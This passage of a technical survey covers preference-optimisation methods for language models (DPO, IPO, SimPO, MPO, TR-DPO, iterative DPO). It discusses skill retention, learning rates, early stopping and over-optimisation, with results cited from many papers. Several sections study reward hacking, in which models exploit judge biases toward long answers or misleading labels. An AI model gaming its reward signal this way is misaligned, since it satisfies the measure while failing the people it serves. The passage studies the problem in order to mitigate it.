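All these terms act on prompts from the preference data. If those prompts are everyday chat, imitating the preferred answers does nothing specific to preserve the model's maths ability. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* proposes a method, MPO, that drops the reference model and adds a supervised loss on the data used to train the starting model, with an optional further term for pretraining data. The better the starting model fits its supervised data, the more closely this loss approximates forward KL on the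 prompts where the model learned its skills.

The experiments gave Mistral-7B supervised training on either commonsense or maths data, then preference training on HH-RLHF dialogues.

| Test | Before preference training | DPO | IPO | MPO with the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | 84.1% | 80.1% | 81.7% | 86.1% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 64.8% | 58.9% | 58.5% | 67.1% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 17.0% | 12.9% | 12.2% | 16.0% |

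MPO still learned from the preferences. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy that is closer to the dialogue data, it scored within about 1.5 points of DPO and above IPO in both sets of runs. In a separate comparison without the anchor, MPO matched DPO's 62.0% average over a broad set of benchmarks, so dropping the reference model did not visibly lower the average there.

These are the largest benefits of any supervised term discussed here, and they come from the one that covers the skills at risk. But MPO's scores on HellaSwag and GSM8K rose above the starting model's, so the model was still learning from the supervised data, not just preserving those skills. DPO and IPO had no access to these data. The paper warns that training on them again could lead to overfitting, and it didn't vary the weight of the anchor. Running DPO with the same supervised data mixed in would show how much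 of the benefit comes from the extra training and how much from MPO's loss.

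## How much do small learning rates, few epochs and early stopping do?

Whatever the loss rewards, the size and number of updates limit how far a policy can move from its starting distribution. The learning rate scales each update. The number of updates depends on the dataset size, the number of epochs and the batch size, which is the number of preference pairs used per update. Developers can also save checkpoints during training and keep an early one.

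### Early stopping in a linear model

The mathematics is cleanest in linear regression. Suppose gradient descent starts with all weights at zero and takes *t* steps of size η to reduce the squared error. The data vary a lot in some directions and little in others. In a direction with variance *s*, the run covers about 1 − e^(−ηts) of the distance to the full least-squares solution. Ridge regression instead solves the problem completely but adds a penalty of λ times the squared size of the weights, and it covers *s*/(*s* + λ) of the distance. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, show that the two methods behave much alike when

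$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\eta t}$$

| Variance in a direction | Early stopping covers | Ridge covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1λ | 10% | 9% |
| λ | 63% | 50% |
| 10λ | almost 100% | 91% |

For very small steps, the expected squared error of the early-stopped weights is provably at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) extends the link between early stopping and ridge regression to any learning-rate schedule. It shows that the stopped weights exactly solve a ridge problem whose penalty differs between directions.

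Fine-tuning starts from an existing model instead of from zero, so the matching penalty would apply to the squared distance from the starting weights. Doubling either the number of steps or the learning rate halves the strength of that penalty. The weights hardly move in directions that the preference data barely affect, as a developer who wants to preserve other skills would hope.

This is only a rough guide to large language models. Squared error gives the weights a finite solution to approach, while a logistic preference loss may not. A network's outputs don't depend linearly on its weights, so a small distance in weights doesn't guarantee a small KL. Most developers also train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. A weight with a tiny but consistent gradient moves about as fast as one with a large gradient, so directions the data barely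 touch lose much of their protection.

### How far one epoch can move a weight

Adam's rescaling does make a different calculation possible, because one update changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. With 60,000 pairs and a batch size of 128, an epoch has 469 updates. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a weight can therefore move by at most about

$$469 \times 5\times 10^{-7} \approx 2.3\times 10^{-4}$$

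It moves that far only if every update pushes in the same direction at the full learning rate. Lowering the rate steadily to zero halves the distance. If the updates had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the typical movement would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

For a weight of size 0.02, the maximum is a change of about 1%. This doesn't tightly limit how much the model's writing can change, because a network adds up many such changes. For example, a unit with 4,096 inputs of size 1, and weights of size 0.02 with random signs, typically has an output of size about 1.3. If every weight shifts by 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by almost 1.

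Near the starting point, KL is also roughly proportional to the square of the distance the weights have moved, so if that distance grows in proportion to the number of steps, KL grows with the square of the number of steps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, saw approximately this pattern in online training without a KL penalty. By the same reasoning, dividing the learning rate by five could divide KL by 25 after the same number of steps. Çağatan and Akgün cut the learning rate by that factor, from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁷, when they got SimPO to work on Pythia-1B.

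### Losses with no end point

Stopping matters most when the loss has no finite minimum. SimPO's loss has none if the training pairs are separable, meaning that the model can rank all of them correctly and keep widening every gap at once. With β = 2 and γ = 1.6, the loss is 0.087 when the gap between the chosen and rejected responses is 2 nats per token, 0.012 when it is 3 and 0.0017 when it is 4. An average log-probability can't rise above zero, so the gap can keep growing only if the rejected responses become ever less likely. The final model therefore depends on when training stops.

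Real datasets can come close to this. *Zephyr* (2023), which describes training a seven-billion-parameter chat model on AI feedback, reports perfect accuracy on the training pairs after one epoch of DPO.

DPO has the same problem when the recorded preferences are unanimous. Yet trained DPO models resemble the reference model, and more so when β is large. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) attributes this to implicit constraints. For example, when training lasts a single epoch at a fixed learning rate, the model can reach only the policies that a limited number of updates allows.

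Those constraints also undermine DPO's link to RLHF, since the derivation assumes that training can reach any policy. Hu and colleagues prove that when training can only search some policies, DPO and RLHF can have different best policies, even if RLHF has a perfect reward model. They tested this on a bandit with three responses by adding the same weight-decay penalty to both objectives. The two policies were practically identical without the penalty and became very different as it grew. So if a DPO model stays close to its starting distribution because its developer stopped training early, DPO's derivation from KL-penalised training doesn't explain the closeness.

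*Explicit Preference Optimization* covers a broad family of losses that includes DPO and IPO. It proves that, under mild assumptions, a policy that minimises one of these losses and improves on prompts where the reference model was poor must get worse on prompts where the reference model was already ideal. Stopping training sooner should reduce that damage, but it also reduces the improvement.

### Quality and KL within one epoch

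The most thorough offline evidence comes from the over-optimization study by Rafailov and colleagues. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β. Each run made one pass over 92,000 pairs, with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset, at checkpoints during the epoch and at its end.

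Even with these conservative settings, models trained with each of the three losses over-optimised. As KL grew, their win rate rose and then fell. Most runs with weak constraints performed best after training on only 25% of the data, then got worse as KL kept rising.

A quarter of this epoch is about 180 updates, and the learning rate was warming up from zero for the first 150. When these runs peaked, the sum of the learning rates over their updates was only about a sixth of what it would be by the end of the epoch. The checkpoints are too far apart to locate the peak exactly, but one epoch at a low learning rate was clearly too long for a small β.

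Rafailov and colleagues fitted the results with a formula that Gao and colleagues had found for online training. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and *a* and *b* are fitted constants, the gain in quality is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The gain peaks at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1) and returns to zero at *d* = e^(*a*/*b*), which is e times the peak *d* and about 7.4 times the peak KL. On this curve, a policy whose gain peaks at 10 nats loses all of it by 74 nats. The formula fitted the win rates with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well. The data therefore don't establish the logarithm, and any extrapolation to much larger KL is uncertain.

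Under the same constraints, the 1B model reached much higher KL than the larger models and began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the 6.9B model over-optimised least. In online training, by contrast, Gao and colleagues found that 1.2B and 6B policies reached their best quality at almost the same KL.

One possible explanation is that an offline policy is also its own reward model. In the online experiments, both policies learned from the same separate reward model, and quality did improve when that reward model was larger. A small Pythia may over-optimise early because it ranks summaries poorly, not because small policies drift more easily. The offline experiment can't separate these explanations because the policy and the reward model are the same network.

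At the same β, IPO reached lower KL than DPO and SLiC and was less prone to over-optimization, with little or none in the 6.9B model. This supports the theoretical case for IPO, but comparing the losses at the same β is unfair because a given β constrains IPO more tightly than DPO. When Tang and colleagues tuned β for each loss, the losses reached similar peak quality.

The pattern isn't limited to Pythia and summaries. DPO and SLiC runs with Gemma-2-2B on HH-RLHF dialogues showed similar trends.

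The training statistics don't show when to stop. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between how accurately the policy ranked preference pairs and its win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The loss was no more informative, so choosing when to stop requires an outside judge.

### Two epochs and importance weights

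In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B, on the same summarisation task for two epochs, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a batch size of 64. An eight-billion-parameter reward model both labelled the training pairs and scored the results.

At β = 0.01, DPO performed best after training on 30–40% of the data, then got worse as KL rose. Adding a supervised loss term or a length penalty didn't prevent the decline. The same judge labeled the training data and evaluated the policies, so a mismatch between the labels and the evaluation can't explain it.

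Among the existing methods, only χPO avoided the decline. This counts in its favour, although Çağatan and Akgün couldn't reproduce its earlier results on Pythia.

The researchers' own method, IS-DPO, multiplies each pair's loss by an importance weight,

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

with a cap to stop a few pairs from dominating. The weight is meant to make the stored pairs count as if the current policy had written them. It shrinks when the two responses together become less likely, which is what happens in likelihood displacement. In the earlier example with three possible responses, the pair's weight would be 0.33 under policy A but 0.001 under policy B, which almost always produces the unseen response. Training would practically stop under B.

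At β = 0.01, IS-DPO's KL levelled off at about 30 nats and its quality didn't decline. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to early stopping, but without needing an evaluation set to choose when to stop. For long responses, the weight acts almost like an on/off switch for each pair. If both responses have lost 5 nats of log-probability, which is only 0.025 nats per token over 200 tokens, the pair's weight is already below 0.0001. But reducing the weight doesn't restore probability that has already moved elsewhere.

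IS-DPO does more than keep the model close to its starting distribution, since at β = 0.1 it moved further than the other methods and also performed better. In one-epoch runs on HH-RLHF with β = 0.05, GPT-4 preferred its answers to the dataset's preferred answers 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. The standard deviation over three seeds was just under one point, so the difference is probably real. On AlpacaEval 2, IS-DPO won 6.3% of comparisons and DPO won 5.8%, a difference too small to mean much.

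### When more epochs help

*Zephyr* suggests that DPO doesn't always have to be brief. Its best model had one epoch of supervised training followed by three epochs of DPO. Accuracy on the training pairs was perfect after one epoch of DPO, which looks like severe overfitting, yet scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval didn't suffer.

In *Zephyr*, longer DPO training made the model worse if the supervised stage had lasted more than one epoch. The paper doesn't establish why. The extra supervised training may have already concentrated the model's predictions on a few tokens, which is when Ren and Sutherland expect the squeezing effect to be strongest.

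This is hard to compare directly with the summarisation results because *Zephyr* used a stronger model and varied chat prompts. It also judged epochs by chat benchmarks, which can improve while KL grows and other skills decline, and it chose the number of epochs using one of the benchmarks it reported. The safest reading is that fitting the training pairs perfectly doesn't by itself ruin a chat model, and that the right number of epochs depends on the model and its earlier training.

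Repeating data also did no harm in a related case. When Gao and colleagues trained reward models for four epochs instead of one, the quality of the resulting responses didn't change. Training for one epoch on four times as much fresh data improved it substantially.

### Is a KL penalty better than stopping early?

Gao and colleagues tested this in online training. They used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of the true judge to label data for smaller reward models. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against one of the smaller models, with KL penalties of different strengths.

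A penalised run settled closer to its starting policy, at a lower KL, but its true quality there was the same as that of an unpenalised run passing through the same KL. At a given KL, the penalty raised the score from the small reward model but not the true score. Gao and colleagues conclude that the penalty affects true quality much as early stopping does, though they warn that this could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

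Even in their unpenalised runs, PPO, the algorithm they used, discouraged each update from moving far from a recent version of the policy, which slowed the growth of KL from the starting model. This restraint seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they don't know why.

If the result carries over to offline training, losing the explicit KL penalty matters less than it seems, as long as the developer stops training at the right time. In Song and colleagues' experiments, HyPO's KL penalty raised win rates as well as lowering KL, which seems to be evidence against this, but DPO had probably run too long. A better comparison would use an earlier DPO checkpoint with the same KL as HyPO, which might have done just as well.

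A penalty still has a practical advantage because it works without anyone monitoring training, while early stopping needs a reliable evaluation and someone to act on it.

### What published recipes use

Two early open recipes trained for longer than is now usual. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the report on the Tülu 2 chat models, used three epochs of DPO at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, with β = 0.1 and a batch size of 32. *OLMo* (2024) followed it, with the same learning rate, β and number of epochs. Neither used weight decay, and OLMo's learning rate fell to zero by the end of the run.

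*Tulu 3* (2024), which started from Llama 3.1 models, cut this to a single epoch. It used length-normalised DPO with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the 8B model and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the 70B model. The 8B run took ten hours on eight H100 processors.

The learning rate alone is a poor guide to how far a run can move a model's weights. The table applies four sets of published settings to the same hypothetical dataset of 60,000 pairs and shows the farthest a weight could move if every update moved it in the same direction at the full learning rate.

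| Settings | Learning rate | Batch size | Epochs | Updates | Largest movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 128 | 1 | 469 | 0.00023 |
| Meng and colleagues, SimPO on Llama-3-Instruct | 10⁻⁶ | 128 | 1 | 469 | 0.00047 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, summarisation | 10⁻⁶ | 64 | 2 | 1,875 | 0.0019 |
| *Camels in a Changing Climate* | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 32 | 3 | 5,625 | 0.0028 |

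The top and bottom rows have the same learning rate, but the bottom one allows twelve times as much movement. The actual difference is probably smaller, because small batches give noisier gradients and more of the updates cancel out. Still, saying that a run used a low learning rate isn't useful without also giving the batch size and number of epochs.

Preference training also tends to use much lower learning rates than supervised training. For most Tülu 2 models, the supervised rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵, forty times the DPO rate. The lower rate makes sense because a contrastive loss can keep lowering the probability of rejected responses indefinitely.

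### Which settings developers have tested

A successful model trained for one epoch at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ doesn't show that those settings were necessary. OLMo took its DPO settings from Tülu 2, so the two recipes are closer to one piece of evidence than two. The reports that compare several values are more informative.

*Tulu 3* compared learning rates for its 70B model on two mixtures of preference data and chose 2 × 10⁻⁷. It also tried several losses, including plain DPO and SimPO, but only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting checkpoint overall.

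*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) tested five DPO learning rates from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ on development checkpoints, and 2 × 10⁻⁶ worked best. That is four times the rate Tülu 3 used for its 8B model, and the report notes that OLMo 2 needed significantly higher rates than the recipe for Llama 3.1. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a study of what makes preference pairs useful, tuned DPO at lower learning rates, between 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, with β at 5 or 10.

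The learning rates in these searches span a factor of fifty, so no single "small" rate suits every model. Values of β as large as 5 usually multiply length-normalised log-ratios. On a 200-token response, a β of 5 on the average log-ratio per token has the same effect as a β of 0.025 on the total, so β didn't necessarily constrain the Delta Learning runs more tightly than the older ones.

These searches compared learning rates by benchmark score, so they don't show how far each model moved. Ahrabian and colleagues measured KL on the models' own responses across a grid that covered one and three epochs and learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵, but they broke the results down by loss, β and margin, not by learning rate or number of epochs. A lower β gave DPO models that were better on average but more variable, and some of that variation presumably came from the learning rate.

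Meng and colleagues still provide the clearest ablation of the learning rate. The highest rate they tested gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct its best chat scores but made it much worse at maths, so a developer who tested only chat would have chosen that rate.

Choosing checkpoints by a broad set of tests can itself limit how far a model drifts from its starting distribution. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes doing this in its supervised stage, which lasted two epochs to avoid overfitting. The team swept learning rates and used its evaluation suite to pick the best candidate checkpoints. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* evaluated its models on eleven benchmarks, including maths, coding, general knowledge and chat.

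If developers choose in this way, runs that damaged the tested skills seldom become published models. Released models may look close to their starting points partly because developers did not release the others. But this selection works only on the skills the tests cover, so a checkpoint that can no longer handle Welsh will still pass all eleven of those benchmarks.

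## When does the model exploit flaws in the preference signal?

DPO can reward-hack even though it trains no separate reward model. Its implicit reward, β times the log-ratio to the reference model, can pick up accidental features of the labels. Suppose judges slightly favour answers with bullet points, whatever their quality. Giving bullet points more probability then lowers the loss, so the model may end up using them far more often than the preferred responses did.

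The accidental feature that researchers have measured most is length, which is easy to count and which many judges like.

### How a small bias becomes a large one

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF dialogues and TL;DR summaries. Preferred responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens versus 75.7 for the dialogues and 37.9 versus 35.2 for the summaries. Yet the trained models' answers were about twice as long on average, well outside the usual range of the training data. Models trained with a smaller β wrote longer answers.

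A rough calculation shows why the stored pairs don't prevent this. Suppose a model stops after each token with probability 1/80, so its answers average 80 tokens. Halving that probability doubles the average length. But the log-ratio of a stored 80-token answer changes by only −0.19 nats and that of a 76-token answer by −0.22, so the gap between them changes by less than 0.03 nats. The loss therefore barely limits length, and a weak but consistent push toward longer answers can make them much longer. A true KL penalty wouldn't limit length much either, because doubling it in this example adds only 0.31 nats of reverse KL.

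Park and colleagues also checked whether DPO's implicit reward depends on length. They found little or no relation on stored responses, but length explained 30–46% of the variance in reward on the models' own answers. They interpret this as a bias that appears only outside the training distribution.

Part of that correlation is arithmetic, though. The log-ratio of a policy's own answers grows with their length on average, as sequence KL does, even if the policy doesn't favor longer answers. The doubling of answer length is therefore better evidence of exploitation than the regression.

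Rafailov and colleagues repeated the regression at several model sizes and checkpoints, fitting

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \hat\gamma\,|y| + \varepsilon$$

to the models' own responses on held-out prompts. Length explained much more of the variance for the 1B model than for the larger ones. At every size, it also explained more when KL was small. The arithmetic effect should get stronger as KL grows, so it doesn't account for this.

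They hypothesize that a model with little capacity, or little room to move from its starting distribution, relies on the simplest features in the data. If so, a tight restraint affects what a policy learns as well as how far it moves, and length is among the last features the policy stops relying on as the restraint tightens. But the regression measures length's share of the reward, not the length of the answers, and Park and colleagues' models still wrote shorter answers when β was large.

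### Taking length out of the reward

The obvious remedy is to charge for each token. Park and colleagues subtract α|*y*| from the reward in the RLHF objective and then follow the DPO derivation. The result is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

With α = 0.01, a pair starts with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.50 if the preferred response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the shorter response was preferred.

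The correction brought answer lengths much closer to those of the starting model without significantly changing win rate. Models with the correction and a small β wrote answers about as long as those of plain DPO models with β = 0.5, but their win rates were close to 20% better on dialogues and 15% better on summaries. They also had higher KL. A policy can evidently move far from the starting model without becoming wordy, and Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between length and KL.

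The correction also kept training useful for longer. On the dialogues, plain DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the starting model's. After that, only length and KL kept growing. With the correction, the win rate improved steadily over two epochs. The final model beat plain DPO's final model with less than 40% of the KL and answers about half as long.

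Park and colleagues suggest that plain DPO quickly exploits the bias of GPT-4, their judge, toward long answers. But GPT-4 was not used in training, so the policy can't have learned that bias from it. More likely, the people who labelled the data have a similar bias, so training and evaluation both rewarded length.

Correcting for length didn't remove over-optimization. When Rafailov and colleagues applied the same correction to Pythia 2.8B on summaries, win rates still rose and then fell as KL grew, and the correction may have made the decline worse. At low KL, the corrected model had lower raw win rates than plain DPO. A length penalty addresses one known flaw, and the policy can still exploit others.

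The benefit of correcting for length also looks small on newer models. Meng and colleagues found that the correction raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 17.4% for Mistral-Base, but lowered it from 18.2% to 17.6% for Llama-3-Base. It added less than a point for the two Instruct models. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), however, argues that DPO's optimisation is itself sensitive to length, and changes how the loss counts a response's likelihood. The resulting models wrote answers 10–40% shorter and performed better.

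### SimPO without its division by length

In a reference-free method, length can distort the loss even if the judges have no bias. Without its division by length, SimPO would score a response by the plain sum of its log-probabilities. A preferred response of 200 tokens at −1 nat each would score −200, and a rejected one of 100 tokens would score −100. To reverse that order without changing the rejected response's score, training would have to raise the preferred response's average above −0.5 nats per token. If the preferred response were the shorter one, it would already lead by 100 nats, and the pair would have almost no effect on training. The model would therefore learn mostly from pairs in which the longer response won, and would learn to make long text probable.

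Meng and colleagues ran this ablation. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and, for Mistral-Base, the rank correlation between a held-out response's length and its average log-probability.

| Measure | SimPO | SimPO without length normalisation | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, Mistral-Base | 21.5% | 11.9% | 15.1% |
| Win rate, Mistral-Instruct | 32.1% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
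| Correlation of length and log-probability | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.59 |

SimPO divides a response's log-probability by its length during training. The resulting model's correlation between response length and average log-probability is similar to the starting model's, so the division seems to prevent most of the bias toward longer responses. When the preferred response was shorter than the rejected one, a model trained without the division gave the preferred response a lower average log-probability.

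DPO sums the log-probabilities of a response's tokens and subtracts the reference model's sum. A long response has a low total under both models, so most of the effect of length cancels. This correction has little to do with limiting drift, and SimPO achieves it with less computation by dividing by response length. CPO does neither, and its answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's, even though its loss includes a supervised term.

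The correlation imperfectly predicts how long a model's answers are. DPO has a much higher correlation than SimPO, but its answers were about the same length or slightly shorter.

### Rare responses with misleading labels

Length bias comes from a pattern across many labels. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) shows that a single unlucky label can also mislead training if the dataset contains few examples of a response. In what the paper calls Type I reward hacking, a rare, poor response happens to win its comparison, and training makes it more likely. In Type II, a rare, good response happens to lose, and training makes it less likely.

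Their proofs use a toy problem with three possible responses and rewards between 0 and 1. In the Type I example, the starting model chooses all three equally often and the data cover the best response well. DPO, IPO and SimPO still fall short of the best available policy by more than 0.15 in expected reward, with a probability of at least

$$\frac{1}{e(1+e)} \approx 10\%$$

whatever their settings and however large the dataset. χPO fails in the same way if β is at most 1/3. One can get the same figure by multiplying two chances. A response that should appear about once in a large dataset appears exactly once about 37% of the time, and under Bradley-Terry a response with a reward of 0 beats one with a reward of 1 about 27% of the time.

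In this example, Rashidinejad and Tian limit the score that a policy can give each response, which keeps every allowed policy close to the starting model, within about 0.12 nats of KL divergence. A low KL therefore doesn't rule out that a model has exploited flaws in its labels.

For Type II, the starting model is already the best available policy, and training makes it worse by more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least 10%. Adding a supervised term to DPO doesn't prevent this, because the term protects only preferred responses, and the good response appears in the data only as a rejected one.

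A language model also learns from similar examples, so if a judge mislabels the only question about drug doses, hundreds of other medical answers may partly correct the mistake. The proofs show that the failure is possible, but not how often it happens in practice.

These results are consistent with Huang and colleagues' guarantee for χPO, because that guarantee assumes that the starting model wrote the responses and Rashidinejad and Tian don't. Their method, POWER-DL, changes the objective to favour responses that the data cover well, and adjusts the preference labels during training so that untrustworthy pairs stop producing a gradient. It beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard. Because POWER-DL makes several changes at once, we can't tell from these gains how much of DPO's shortfall was due to misleading labels on rare responses.

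### Fixing or resetting the reference model

A flaw in the judge matters more when training repeats. In each round of iterative DPO, the current model writes new responses, a judge picks winners and losers, and the model trains on those pairs. Training within each round is offline, but a pattern that one round strengthens appears in the next round's responses, where the judge can reward it again.

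The developer also has to choose a reference model for each round. It can stay fixed at the original model, or it can reset to the latest one. In the ideal case, where every round finds the exact optimum for the same reward *r*, a fixed reference gives the same policy however many rounds there are. With a reset before each round, the reweighting compounds:

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{T\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

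Here π₀ is the original model and *T* is the number of rounds. A fixed reference limits the total distance from π₀, but resetting the reference each round limits only the distance moved in that round. Three rounds with β = 0.1 then amount to one round with β = 0.033. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the limit on KL from π₀ rises from 20 nats to 60.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for updating both the reference model and the source of responses. This shifts the set of policies reachable through training towards better responses, which the original model may hardly ever produce.

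*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared the two choices on maths problems. The model, Gemma-1.1-it-7B, could run Python code while solving a problem, and a program labelled each solution by checking the final answer. Every round used new prompts.

| Stage | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 77.5% | 46.1% |
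| Reset reference, round 1 | 81.5% | 49.1% |
| Reset reference, round 2 | 82.5% | 49.7% |
| Reset reference, round 3 | 83.9% | 51.2% |
| Fixed reference, final model | 79.9% | 48.0% |

Keeping the reference model fixed and resetting it to the latest model are identical in round 1, when the latest model is still the original one. The fixed-reference run finished below the round 1 scores, so it seems to have got worse after that. Xiong and colleagues suspect that resetting works better here because it effectively maximises reward without a penalty, and checking the final answer is more accurate than a typical judge of chat.

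Even this check was flawed, because the models sometimes memorised an answer and gave it after faulty reasoning. The researchers therefore removed solutions in which the code failed and the model ignored the error but still gave the right answer.

Limiting each step remained important. With resets, a KL coefficient of 0.1 gave better final results than 0.01 or 0.5. The weakest penalty produced the biggest gain in round 1, but those models quickly lost variety, leaving less useful solutions to compare in later rounds. When all samples came from the latest model, MATH accuracy stopped improving in round 3. Taking a third of them from the previous round's model kept accuracy rising. Adding a supervised term lowered the final scores on both tests.

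### Resetting during a single offline run

Developers can also reset the reference without collecting new responses. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, call their version TR-DPO, for "trust region". A soft update blends the policy's weights into the reference model after every training step:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\pi_\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

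A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps.

Each reset returns the gap on every pair to zero and DPO's weight to one half. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that DPO's loss becomes too flat as the gap widens, so a policy that has started to lower the probability of the stored responses has trouble raising it again. Resetting restores the curvature. In the three-choice toy problem of Rafailov and colleagues, TR-DPO moved probability back to the preferred sequence, while DPO left some on sequences outside the data.

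On HH-RLHF dialogues with Pythia 2.8B, the TR-DPO models ended further from the original model than the DPO models did. But at the same high KL, GPT-4 rated the TR-DPO models' answers higher on qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. TR-DPO also performed well with Llama 3. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

| Model and measure | DPO | TR-DPO, soft updates | TR-DPO, hard updates |
|---|---|---|---|
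| Llama-3-Base, length-controlled | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3-Base, raw | 15.5% | 23.9% | 25.7% |
| Llama-3-Instruct, length-controlled | 40.3% | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3-Instruct, raw | 37.9% | 46.8% | 47.2% |

For Llama-3-Instruct, the raw win rate rose by about nine points and the length-controlled win rate by about three, so longer answers probably account for some of the gain. Gorbatovski and colleagues also took the DPO scores from Meng and colleagues instead of running DPO themselves. On Pythia 6.9B, soft updates with α = 0.6 lost to plain DPO more often than they beat it on both dialogues and summaries.

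The Llama runs used soft updates with α = 0.8, which means the reference model trails the policy by only about a quarter of a training step on average. The log-ratios therefore stay close to zero and can't do much to pull the policy back towards the original model. These models must have stayed usable mostly for another reason, most likely the limited number of updates.

Repeated rounds of training carry more risk. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) ran cycles of DPO on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and tracked two traits it calls "lucky" and "bliss". Both traits grew stronger when each cycle continued from the previous model, and in some runs they became extreme, but they mostly didn't grow when each cycle restarted from the initial model. Sentences also became drastically shorter as the traits grew, so a model trained in rounds doesn't always become wordier.

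### At which round do the gains stop?

The clearest case of length exploitation across rounds is in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024). They trained OpenChat-3.5, a seven-billion-parameter chat model, for three rounds and reset the reference model each round. From the second round on, a 34-billion-parameter reward model served as the judge, and one version added Park and colleagues' length term with α = 0.02.

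| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.7% | 12.4% | 13.0% | 6.59 |
| DPO on the first round's pairs | 29.6% | 30.4% | 22.1% | 6.50 |
| Three rounds, no length term | 45.5% | 57.6% | 18.1% | 6.41 |
| Three rounds with the length term | 50.5% | 50.3% | 20.7% | 7.02 |

Without the length term, answers averaged about 5,600 characters by round 3, nearly three times as long as GPT-4's, and contained meaningless repetition and needlessly complex reasoning. The model would have looked very successful on AlpacaEval alone, even by the length-controlled measure, but its Arena-Hard and MT-Bench scores were both lower than after DPO on the first round's pairs.

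With the length term, answers stayed at about 2,000 characters, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 29.4% to 42.1% and then 50.5%. The reward model's average score for the responses also rose each round. But accuracy on GSM8K, which doesn't depend on a judge's preferences, fell from 73.7% after round 1 to 66.4% and then 65.8%. The final Arena-Hard score was also slightly lower than the score after DPO on the first round's pairs. The length term stopped the most visible exploitation, but some of the remaining gains may have come from matching a judge's preferences without making the answers better.

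A model can also judge its own responses. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write responses to new prompts, score them out of five and train on the best and worst with DPO. Its raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 9.9% after supervised training to 15.4% and 20.4% after two rounds of DPO, but didn't improve in maths and logical reasoning. The model's judgements also came to agree more with human rankings, though two rounds are too few to tell whether its judgement would keep up with further training.

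Other studies ran more rounds. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses the implicit reward of a DPO model to label that model's new responses. *BideDPO* (2025) trains an image generator, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trains a model to turn another model's internal activations into text, and *TPMM-DPO* (2026) tests different reference models for iterative DPO. The table counts only rounds of DPO.

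| Study | Rounds | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 2 | win rate still rising at the end |
| Xiong and colleagues, reset reference | 3 | accuracy still rising at the end |
| Liu and colleagues, with the length term | 3 | win rate still rising, maths lower from round 2 |
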